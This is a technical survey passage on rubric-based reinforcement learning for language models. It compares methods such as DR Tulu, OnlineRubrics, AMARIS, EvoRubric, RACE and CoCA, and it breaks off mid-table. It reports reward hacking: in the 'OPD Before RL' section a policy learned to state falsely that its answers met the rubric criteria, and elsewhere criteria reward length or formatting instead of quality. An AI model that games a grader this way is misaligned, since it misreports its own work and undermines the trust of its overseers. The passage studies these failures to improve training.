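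A clearer practical benefit may be less judging. The same model can predict which unjudged criterion would be most informative about the current rollouts, so the judge can skip the others. With half as many verdicts, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

### Making the prompt harder instead

If all the answers to an easy request are excellent, no weighting of its rubric will separate them. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) changes the request instead. At the start of each epoch, a tutor model compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If it finds them equally good and sees no meaningful weakness, it adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. For example, it might require that everything on a packing list fit in a small backpack. The tutor keeps the original request and its criteria.

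The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 real chat prompts, with Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. The table shows the average over five measures from three tests of instruction-following:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 51.0 |
| Prompts rewritten for the policy (EVA) | 51.0 |
| Requirements added by the tutor | 52.0 |

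Adapting the prompt raised scores by about a point more than adapting the rubric, although adapting the rubric did slightly better on InFoBench. The tests all measure how well a model follows detailed requirements, which is the skill the added requirements train, so the result may not carry over to advice or creative writing. The scheme also only adds requirements, so it can't simplify a prompt on which every answer fails.

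### False passes and missing criteria

A criterion can look saturated because the policy has learned to get the judge to pass answers that don't meet it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that was trained first to imitate answers from a model that could see the rubrics, and then on rubric rewards from RubricHub's science set. It increasingly produced answers that said they met the criteria but didn't. One answer with a perfect score said it was "at least 7000 words long" and satisfied the rubric.

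By step 600, a keyword search found such claims in 75.2% of this policy's answers. When the team regraded those answers with the same judge but told it not to accept claims as evidence, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Based on the original verdicts, POW3R or Focal Reward would have counted criteria as mastered and moved weight away from them, even though the policy had not met them.

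No choice of weights can make up for a missing criterion. Two answers with the same verdict on every criterion get the same reward under any weights, and also under the item response reward. To separate them, a person or a model has to compare the answers and write a criterion for the difference.

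## Adding criteria by comparing the model's current answers (DR Tulu)

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write research reports and adds criteria to the rubric throughout training. The new criteria come from comparing reports the model has just written, and each stays in the rubric only while it distinguishes between the model's reports.

### Why research reports need new criteria

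In a deep research task, a user asks an open question, such as how a field has developed in recent years. The model plans its work, searches the web and scientific papers, and writes a long report with citations. Each citation should point to a passage that supports the claim.

Nobody can list everything such a report must contain before searching. Important papers may be newer than the training data of the model that writes the rubric, and the policy may find a source that the rubric doesn't include. A model writing a rubric from memory also tends to be vague. For example, it may require the report to discuss benchmarks without naming the two that matter. Shao and colleagues found that only 22% of criteria written without a search were specific, compared with 56% of those written with search results in view.

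### The loop, step by step

The policy, DR Tulu-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its training treats each prompt as follows:

1. Before training, the team searches for the question and gives the results to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes an initial rubric. These criteria are persistent, meaning that they stay in the rubric until training ends.
2. When the prompt comes up in training, the policy writes eight reports, running its own searches for each.
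3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight reports, the searches behind them and the current rubric, and proposes up to five new criteria. A positive criterion describes a strength or a newly found fact that the rubric doesn't cover. A negative one describes a fault, such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look precise.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The combined score is the main part of the reward, and GRPO updates the policy.
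5. A filter then calculates how widely the eight scores on each added criterion spread. It deletes criteria with no spread and keeps at most five of the rest for the next time the prompt comes up.

The filter ranks added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores across the eight reports. A criterion that four reports fully meet and four miss has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible value. The standard deviation is 0.33 if only one report meets the criterion, and 0.25 if four reports earn full credit and four earn half. When more than five added criteria have a nonzero standard deviation, the filter keeps the five highest-ranked.

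New criteria affect the reward as soon as GPT-4.1 proposes them, because the filter runs only after scoring. The surviving criteria next apply when their prompt returns, roughly 280 steps later, since each step uses 32 of about 9,000 prompts. By then the policy has changed, and GPT-4.1 can add criteria based on the newer reports.

The filter deletes both saturated and out-of-reach criteria, so the added part of the rubric can become easier as well as harder. It also deletes penalties that have worked, because the scores on a criterion no longer vary when none of the eight reports contains the fault. If the fault comes back later, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again.

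The persistent criteria have a different weakness, because the instructions for writing them ask for several precise requirements in each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria with several parts were the most common source of wrongly awarded credit. DR Tulu's judge can at least give half credit when a report meets only some of the requirements.

DR Tulu's rubric writer, GPT-4.1, stays the same throughout training, whereas EvoRubric and RACE also train theirs. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also compares current answers, but writes separate criteria for planning, research, review and the final answer.

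### Training and results

The team started from Qwen3-8B and first trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, most of them from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then ran for 4,000 steps over 70 days, using about 27,000 hours of high-end GPU time. Smaller rewards encouraged correct formatting, repeated searching and accurate citations.

ScholarQA-CS2 in the table tests literature reviews and scores their citations. Tongyi DeepResearch is a larger open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI Deep Research is a commercial system.

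| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

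(The paper gives 53.9 as the average after imitation, but the four scores average 54.5.)

DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch is smaller than it looks. About two thirds of it comes from ScholarQA-CS2, where Tongyi gets zero for citations because it doesn't produce any. On that test's other two measures, DR Tulu leads by less than 3 points. The comparison with OpenAI's system is rough, since the team ran that system on only 100 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA. The cost difference is much clearer, at about $0.002 per question for DR Tulu and $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

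Better citations also account for about 70% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on ScholarQA-CS2, and the policy had a separate reward for citations. To test that reward's effect, the team continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average scores were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. But both runs had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison doesn't measure its early contribution. In the main run, the team switched the reward off at step 650, then switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped.

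### How much the added criteria contributed

To isolate the effect of the added criteria, Shao and colleagues trained another copy of the model with only the persistent criteria. Its average score on HealthBench, ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearchBench was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The full reinforcement-learning run gained about 12 points over imitation training on the same three tests, so the added criteria probably account for a modest share of the improvement.

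Even those 2 points may not come entirely from adapting the rubric to the policy. GPT-4.1 wrote the added criteria, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini wrote the persistent ones. The full method also used more criteria per prompt and drew on more search results. A closer comparison would have used a fixed rubric with extra criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote based on the starting policy's reports.

Searching before writing the initial rubric helped too. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average over four tests was 56.7 with search-based criteria and 55.6 with criteria written from memory, up from 54.7 before reinforcement learning. Nearly all of this gain was on ScholarQA-CS2, and ResearchQA scores fell with both kinds of rubric.

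The method doesn't depend on a strong rubric writer. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, replaced both GPT models, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6.

### One question and one narrow criterion

A small experiment shows how an added criterion can catch a fault that nobody expected. The team trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, repeatedly on a single request for a comprehensive survey of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a model looks up documents before answering. The initial rubric's only criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper that proposed RAG. One run used only this criterion, and in the other, more could be added during training.

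Some answers contained Python code. In one example, the program loaded a nonexistent file of survey responses, measured how similar the responses were, and ended with the claim that "this code creates a survey" about RAG. The model had apparently confused a survey of research with a questionnaire. Earlier work had found that Qwen models tend to write code when not asked to.

The initial criterion couldn't penalise this, because an answer can mention the right paper and still consist mostly of irrelevant code. In the run with added criteria, the comparison produced a criterion penalising irrelevant code, and answers containing code became less common than in the other run.

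The experiment shows the mechanism working under favourable conditions, because the team deliberately chose a poor initial rubric. An ordinary fixed rubric that asked for a coherent survey in prose might also have discouraged the code. The team counted the answers that contained code but didn't report whether the surveys improved.

### Comparing the policy with an earlier version

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already used comparisons to add criteria to rubrics for chat and science questions. Their method, OnlineRubrics, compares the current policy's answers with those of an older policy, either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. By default it compares eight pairs of answers per prompt. For each pair, OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted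 criteria. A second request merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, which join the human-written rubric for that step only. OnlineRubrics doesn't filter criteria by spread.

DR Tulu illustrates the need for more criteria with an example about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, a detail the researchers consider useful. Both answers get the same score, so training can't discourage the first addition or encourage the second.

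Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the policy gradient, the direction in which training would change the policy's parameters, under the true reward. Let $g_R$ be the gradient under the rubric. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1,$$

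where $w_I$ contains the weights of the missing criteria. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to small parameter changes. If it stays the same, halving the total missing weight halves the largest possible error in the gradient.

The argument assumes that every new criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. A criterion that doesn't belong adds its weight to the bound, so adding criteria can make the update worse. The inequality doesn't show which criteria belong.

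The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics and several kinds of added criteria. AlpacaEval, the chat test, gives an ordinary win rate and one corrected for answer length.

| Added to the human-written rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Nothing | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
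| The same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Comparison with the untrained model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Comparison with the previous step's policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing two answers produced better criteria than examining one. Training with criteria from single answers left the GPQA-Diamond score below the untrained model's. The choice of older policy for the comparison made little difference. On GPQA-Diamond, the better version of OnlineRubrics scored 1.9 points higher than the human-written rubric alone, a difference of about four of the test's 198 questions.

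### Criteria that separate answers by length or format

A criterion can separate answers well without measuring their quality. Suppose four of eight reports use subheadings and seven of the eight warn about a dangerous drug interaction. The subheadings criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the warning criterion has 0.33. If DR Tulu's filter has room for only one of them, it keeps the subheadings criterion. A criterion that favoured the worse reports could also rank as high as one that favoured the better reports, because the standard deviation measures only how much the scores vary.

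The AlpacaEval results suggest that length is a concern, because most of the apparent gain disappears after correcting for it. Training with the human-written rubric alone raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly. Adding criteria from comparisons with the previous policy raised the ordinary rate by another 8.6 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.4.

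Some criteria in OnlineRubrics rewarded concise answers or discouraged long lists. But one criterion for a question about nerve cells, with a weight of 5, rewarded "well-defined sections, subheadings, or bullet points". A policy can learn to add this formatting without learning anything about nerve cells.

In DR Tulu, GPT-4.1 chooses the direction of each new criterion. It is instructed to group the reports by quality before looking for differences, so a mistake in the grouping can lead to a bad criterion. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that when all the answers are poor, a judge may choose between them based on superficial features. They offer this as one possible reason why a policy that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher training reward than one that went through it, but scored much lower on the tests.

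The persistent criteria provide some protection because the filter can't remove them, so a policy that gave up required content for better formatting would lose points. But when all eight reports meet the persistent criteria, these cancel out of the advantages, and only the added criteria determine which reports to encourage. The persistent criteria therefore can't stop the policy from adding useless subheadings to reports that already have the required content.

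Search results also help prevent criteria that reward false claims. In the limewater example, a criterion that rewards saying only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky would teach the policy a mistake, because sulphur dioxide does too. OnlineRubrics tells o3-mini to base criteria on the answers and not on its own knowledge, so a confident error in an answer can become a criterion. In DR Tulu, GPT-4.1 sees the sources that the policy found. A model with web search judged all the checkable claims in a sample of the added criteria to be correct, compared with 94% for criteria written from memory. However, about half of the added criteria made no specific factual claim, and sources can't settle questions such as whether a report needs subheadings.

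### Keeping a record of earlier criteria

DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics both decide what to add based on the current answers. Neither system keeps a record of earlier criteria that made the policy worse, so a criterion that did so 100 steps ago may return. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the model that edits the rubric a searchable memory of the whole training run.

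In AMARIS, a model analyses each rollout for signs of reward hacking, flaws in the rubric and skills to work on next. Another model summarises these analyses for the whole step. Before changing the rubric, AMARIS retrieves the four most recent summaries and runs about ten searches for older records, including earlier changes to the rubric and the reasons for them. GPT-5.1 then decides whether to correct a fault, raise the standard or leave the rubric mostly alone. It can add, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete criteria.

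This gives AMARIS a way to catch misleading criteria, which a measure of spread does not provide. If longer answers keep earning more reward without getting better, the analyses may reveal the pattern over many steps. But the records are judgements by language models, and a wrong diagnosis in memory can influence later changes. Wu and colleagues also warn that irrelevant records can distort an update.

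To separate the effect of memory from the effect of better criteria, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways, each using one rubric for all the prompts in a subject. The third row is a new run that used, unchanged, the rubric AMARIS had reached by the end of training.

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, unchanged | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
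| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final AMARIS rubric, unchanged | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Revising the rubric without memory barely helped, while memory added 1.6 to 2.9 points. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is the most reassuring, because longer or better-formatted answers shouldn't help much on multiple-choice questions. But the version without memory is a reduced form of AMARIS, and the team didn't run DR Tulu or OnlineRubrics for comparison.

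AMARIS uses about 2.7 million tokens per step for its analyses and updates, or more than a billion over a 400-step run. Running this work in the background adds about 5% to training time, compared with 92% when training waits for each update. The rubric can then be one version out of date, but this made little difference to the scores.

The unchanged final rubric did almost as well as the one that kept changing. The changing rubric led by at most 0.4 points on six of the team's seven tests and tied on HealthBench. Repeated tests of a single trained model varied by about a point on each of the three benchmarks in the table. Wu and colleagues interpret the small lead as evidence that different stages of training need different criteria. A simpler reading is that observing the policy during training helped AMARIS find better criteria, and that these criteria kept most of their benefit when used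 unchanged from the start. RARE and MetaRubric test this possibility more directly.

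## Training a model to write the rubrics (EvoRubric and RACE)

DR Tulu, OnlineRubrics and AMARIS give their rubric writers new answers or old records, but don't train them on which of their criteria helped. EvoRubric and RACE each train one model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for those answers. Rubric writing then needs its own reward, and a badly chosen one can make the rubrics worse.

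### Easy criteria and arbitrary criteria

If the rubric writer is rewarded when the policy's answers score well, training favors criteria that almost any answer meets, such as using complete sentences. The writer's and the policy's rewards then both rise without any improvement in the answers.

Rewarding the writer for criteria that separate answers removes this shortcut, but it can favor arbitrary criteria, like the subheadings criterion in the DR Tulu example. It can also favor a criterion that rewards a wrong dose, if half of the answers give that dose. The writer's reward therefore also needs evidence of whether a criterion is right, preferably from a source that training can't change.

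### EvoRubric's three signals

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, give each prompt a fixed base rubric of two to eight criteria, which the untrained model writes. Whenever the prompt comes up in training, the current model writes eight answers. It then reads them alongside the existing criteria and writes four candidate sets of new ones, with up to ten criteria in each. The reward for a set has three parts:

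- Validity: a frozen copy of the initial model looks for six faults, including false medical claims, overlap with the base rubric, and irrelevant demands about length or formatting. This part is the share of criteria that pass.
- Variation: a separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks all eight answers on each valid criterion. This part is the share of valid criteria on which the marks differ, multiplied by the validity share.
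- Agreement: each set gives every answer a total score. This part is the correlation between those scores and the average scores from the other sets, also multiplied by the validity share. A negative correlation counts as zero.

Suppose four of a set's five criteria are valid, three of those four separate the answers, and the set's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the others. Validity is 0.8, variation is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The set earns the sum, 1.88 out of a possible 3, before any penalties for too many criteria or too much text.

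None of these signals is reliable alone. A criterion counts as varying if even one mark differs, so a single judge error can make a saturated criterion look useful. The four sets come from the same model reading the same answers, so they can share a mistake, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The frozen copy can't drift with the writer, but it also doesn't get better at spotting errors.

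EvoRubric also keeps a memory of up to ten added criteria per prompt. Only the set with the highest agreement can contribute to this memory, and its correlation must exceed 0.2. A criterion leaves the memory once every answer meets it or when newer criteria replace it. A criterion that no answer meets stops affecting the reward but stays in memory, so it can become useful later, whereas DR Tulu's filter would delete it. The base rubric always supplies half of the maximum reward for an answer, so the writer can't replace it with something easier.

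For a question about storing insulin, the base rubric covered refrigeration and the usual 28-day limit after opening. Comparing the answers produced more specific criteria, for instance that one long-acting insulin can last up to 56 days and that users should roll cloudy insulin gently instead of shaking it.

### What training the writer added

The team trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on medical, writing and science prompts, with three runs per method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, graded the tests. Over five tests, the smaller model averaged 52.9 with a fixed rubric, 53.2 when an untrained Qwen3 model added criteria during training, and 56.3 with EvoRubric. The larger model averaged 59.1, 59.1 and 61.1. Adding criteria during training barely improved scores when the model writing them was untrained.

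The medical results for the smaller model show what each part contributed:

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Fixed rubric | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Criteria added by frozen Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| Criteria added by GPT-4.1 | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| EvoRubric, no reward for the writer | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| EvoRubric, no variation signal | 38.9 | 51.1 |
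| EvoRubric, no agreement signal | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| EvoRubric, no memory | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| EvoRubric, no validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |

In the GPT-4.1 run, an external model added criteria as in DR Tulu, but without the search and citation training. EvoRubric scored 2.9 points higher than this run on HealthBench and 0.8 points higher on LLMEval-Med, though the second gap is no larger than the typical variation between EvoRubric's own runs. EvoRubric also screens its criteria, which may explain part of its lead. The run with no reward for the writer is a better test of training the writer because it keeps all the screening. It scored 3.6 and 3.8 points lower than the full method on the two benchmarks.

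Removing the validity check lowered the HealthBench score by only 2 points, but it lowered the LLMEval-Med score below that of the untrained model. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked the stored criteria for 20 prompts. Without the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass through the training prompts to 39% after the fourth. Of the final 192 criteria, 30 conflicted with medical facts and 20 made irrelevant demands about length or style. With the check, the invalid share rose only from 1% to 5%. This is direct evidence that rewarding variation and agreement alone can produce a rubric with many bad criteria. The problem was hard to detect from the HealthBench score, which stayed above that of the GPT-4.1 run.

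The annotators also compared complete answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model wrote them. EvoRubric won 21 and lost 14 against the policy with the frozen Qwen3 writer, and won 24 and lost 19 against the policy with the GPT-4.1 writer. Margins this small could be due to chance. EvoRubric's clearest advantages were in conciseness and relevance, while the other policies won more often on completeness.

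### RACE's alternating phases

RACE trains the two roles in turn. Qwen3-8B does both jobs, and a small frozen judge gives each answer one overall score. In the policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each prompt, and what happens next depends on the scores:

- If the scores differ enough, the answers update the policy.
- If the scores barely differ and the answers are nearly identical, RACE skips the group.
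- If the scores barely differ but the answers are varied, RACE treats the rubric as having failed. It skips the group and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the writer.

The rubric phase begins when a large enough share of recent groups, initially 40%, has high scores with little spread. It ends when the writer's average reward stops improving. The thresholds adjust to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, so scores clustered sooner as the policy improved.

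In the rubric phase, the model sees only the prompt and writes eight candidate rubrics. The judge scores the two saved answers under each candidate. Let $m$ be the score of the answer that the old rubric ranked higher, minus the score of the other answer, both under the new rubric. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the same difference under the old rubric. The writer's reward is

$$\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

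If the old scores were 0.84 and 0.80, the denominator is 0.05. A new rubric that gives 0.80 and 0.77 earns 0.6, and one that gives 0.80 and 0.60 earns the maximum of 1. A rubric that reverses the order, giving 0.60 and 0.80, earns −1.

The old rubric therefore determines which answer counts as better, even though RACE has just classified that rubric as a failure. If the old order was wrong, a new rubric that corrects it gets a negative reward. In the team's diagnostic, the old scores were less than 0.025 apart for about 5% of pairs, so the order within those pairs could easily be noise. RACE has no separate check on whether criteria are true. But its writer never sees the answers, so unlike EvoRubric's, it can't build a criterion around an accidental feature of one of them. For the same reason, it can't respond directly to an unexpected fault, the way DR Tulu did with irrelevant code.

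### Results on questions with known answers

Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained a policy on prompts for chat, mathematics, code and other tasks, without reference answers, and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, which switches roles every 50 steps, and 71.0 for training with rubrics from GPT-4.1.

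Because these benchmarks have known answers or automatic tests, a policy can't raise its score by exploiting the training judge. But they don't measure advice or long-form writing, where rubrics are most useful. The team averaged RACE's scores over three runs but took the other methods' scores from earlier reports, and the comparison doesn't include the model's scores before training. RACE's lead also depends on its settings, since shortening the target phases, or aiming to skip fewer groups, lowered its average to 71.4, almost the same as EvoLM's.

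The team tested the rubrics on RewardBench 2, in which a judge has to identify the better answers. With the training judge, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 and EvoLM's 46.0. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the scores were 65.7 and 63.4, so RACE's advantage doesn't depend only on the small judge used in training. But a good score on this test doesn't guarantee a good reward. The preference model Skywork scored 86.4, yet the policy trained with it had the lowest benchmark average, 63.5. Tied groups didn't become much rarer during RACE's training, although the rubric writer's reward directly targets them.

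### One rubric at three points in training

The team followed RACE's rubric for a single problem, which asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48:

| Step | Criteria, in brief |
|---|---|
| 50 | Gives 144; derives the perimeter relation; uses a suitable maximization method; explains why the best shape is a square; is clear |
| 350 | Sets up the perimeter and area equations; substitutes $y = 24 - x$ to get $A = 24x - x^2$; gives a valid argument for the maximum; justifies 144 |
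| 700 | Sets up perimeter and area; maximizes the area; justifies the square; gives 144 square units; progresses clearly from setup to solution |

The rubric went from five criteria to four and back to five. At step 350 it was easiest for a small judge to check, but it could have penalized a correct solution that used symmetry instead of the listed substitution. By step 700 the rubric no longer required that substitution and was close to the one from step 50.

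Across 100 prompts, the average number of criteria went from 5.5 to 4.9 to 5.0. The share of criteria containing a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18%, and the share that were only short labels fell from 21% to 10%. The rubrics became more specific without gaining criteria, but these figures describe only the wording of the criteria, not whether they are correct.

### Correct answers, human preferences and physicians' rubrics

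EvoRubric checks its criteria with a frozen copy of its initial model, and RACE relies on a frozen judge and the old rubric's ranking. Other methods use information from outside the models. RLCER, from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses correct final answers. Rubric-ARM (Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a different system from EvoRubric, uses physicians' rubrics.

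| System | Guide to good criteria | Training judge | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubric | Frozen initial model and agreement between sets | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as grader |
| RACE | Old rubric's ranking | Qwen3-1.7B | Known answers and automatic tests |
| RLCER | Correct final answers | Specially trained 4-billion-parameter model | Known answers |
| Rubric-ARM | Human preferences | Trained with the writer | Known answers, in RACE's comparison |
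| EvoRubrics | Physicians' rubrics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 as grader |

RLCER trains a model on mathematics problems and uses rubrics to judge the reasoning that leads to an answer. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions and a set of criteria for each solution. A criterion is valid if only some solutions meet it and meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. The reward for writing criteria is the share that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting.

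An easy criterion gets no reward under this rule, but an irrelevant one can still pass by chance. If four of the eight solutions are correct and four meet an unrelated criterion, the correlation exceeds 0.2 about 24% of the time. The rule also can't validate any criteria when the eight solutions are all correct or all wrong.

The larger RLCER policy averaged 48.3 over seven tests, compared with 46.9 for training on final answers alone. The smaller policy averaged 42.9, compared with 42.1. When Sheng and colleagues removed the rubric writer's reward for valid criteria, the policy's rubric scores rose during training, but the criteria became no better at predicting correct answers. With the reward, the criteria's correlation with correct answers rose and high rubric scores became harder to earn. This supports checking the criteria against an outside standard, such as known answers, though the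 paper leaves tasks without known answers to future work.

Human preferences are available for almost any task, and Rubric-ARM uses preference labels to train both a rubric writer and a judge, alternating between the two. According to Chen, Jiang and colleagues, the writer then stays frozen while the policy trains, so it can't adapt to changes in the policy. In their comparison, Rubric-ARM's rubrics scored higher than RACE's on RewardBench 2 (56.1 versus 49.2), but the policy trained with Rubric-ARM had a lower average on the benchmarks (70.8 versus 73.0).

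EvoRubrics gives one base model two small sets of extra weights, one for answering (the policy) and one for writing rubrics (the writer), and updates both at every step. Ding and colleagues call the process adversarial because the writer earns more when its rubrics spread out the scores of the policy's current answers. The writer learns what good medical advice contains from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, not from this adversarial pressure. The physicians' rubrics affect two of the writer's four equally weighted rewards. One measures how closely a new rubric resembles the physicians' version, and the other measures how much the policy's answers improve, by the physicians' standards, when it revises them using the new rubric. The remaining two reward the writer for spreading out the scores and for covering different topics.

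The team also trained a version without the physicians' rubrics. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with every reinforcement-learning run starting from the imitation stage:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
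| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy still gained about 10 points on HealthBench. On the other medical test and on the tests of conversation and instruction-following, it scored lower than after the imitation stage alone. Ding and colleagues conclude that interaction between the policy and the writer can provide a rich enough signal by itself, but only the HealthBench result supports this.

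Even that result needs an independent check, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, and the team ran each experiment once. On RubricBench, which tests agreement with human preferences, the judge chose the answer people preferred 51.9% of the time with the trained writer's rubrics and 50.7% with rubrics from the writer after the imitation stage, both close to chance.

The physicians' rubrics didn't prevent serious mistakes in individual criteria either. For a question about urgent warning signs of throat swelling, one generated rubric deducted 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing noise, and another 6 for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. The policy's reward averages several rubrics, which dilutes such errors, but a similarity score for a whole rubric can easily stay high when one criterion has the wrong sign.

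## Tightening mastered criteria and relaxing unreachable ones (CoCA)

The adaptive systems described so far judge answers that the policy writes without seeing the rubric. If every answer misses a criterion, they can't tell whether the policy lacks the ability or just didn't think of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, have the policy answer each prompt both with and without the rubric. Their method, CoCA, then tightens criteria that every answer meets and relaxes criteria that no answer meets. Motwani and colleagues' schedule and Kim and colleagues' tutor, by contrast, only make the task harder. (A later section covers a different method with the same abbreviation.)

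### Five states of a criterion

For each prompt, the policy writes four unguided answers, from the prompt alone, and four guided answers, with the whole rubric added to the prompt. A fixed judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, marks all eight on every criterion. If a criterion describes a fault, an answer succeeds by avoiding it. The success rates in the two groups determine the criterion's state:

| State | Unguided answers that succeed | Guided answers that succeed | What CoCA does |
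|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | All | All | Tightens the wording |
| Learnable | None | At least one | Keeps the wording and tries to teach the guided behavior |
| Too hard | None | None | Relaxes the wording |
| Discriminative | Some | Any number | Keeps the wording and trains on it as usual |
| Regressive | All | Not all | Keeps the wording; training on guided answers may help |

Eight answers are a small sample. If the policy has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion, with or without the rubric, all eight answers miss it about 17% of the time, and CoCA then relaxes it even though the policy can already meet it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chance and judge errors can affect the diagnosis.

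### Why a missed criterion may be within reach

Untrained Qwen3-8B scores 25.9 on HealthBench-Hard when given only the prompts and 71.8 when the rubrics are added to them. In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect for individual criteria. They took the criteria that every answer in a group had missed, showed them to the model that wrote the answers, and asked it to revise an earlier answer. The highest-scoring of four revisions met 43% to 64% of the missed criteria, depending on the model and subject.

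Part of this improvement may come from copying the rubric. If a criterion names a specific blood test, the rubric supplies a fact missing from the unguided answer, and the model may not have known when to recommend that test. Other criteria require something the model can obviously do, such as asking where the user lives. In both cases, the guided answer gives the policy an example to learn from that its unguided answers didn't.

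### One criterion tightened and one relaxed

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the changes with a HealthBench prompt from a clinician who wants recommended intervals for screening and monitoring adverse effects. All eight answers met a criterion about screening, so CoCA tightened it to require an explicit recommendation to repeat the screening. No answer asked for the clinician's location, so CoCA relaxed that criterion to accept answers that acknowledge regional differences. Only guided answers advised documenting the assessments, which made that criterion learnable, so CoCA left its wording unchanged.

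To follow the changes into the reward, suppose these criteria are the whole rubric and are worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The verdicts below are invented:

| Unguided answer | Repeat screening (5) | Regional differences (3) | Documentation (2) | Reward before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | missed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.37 |
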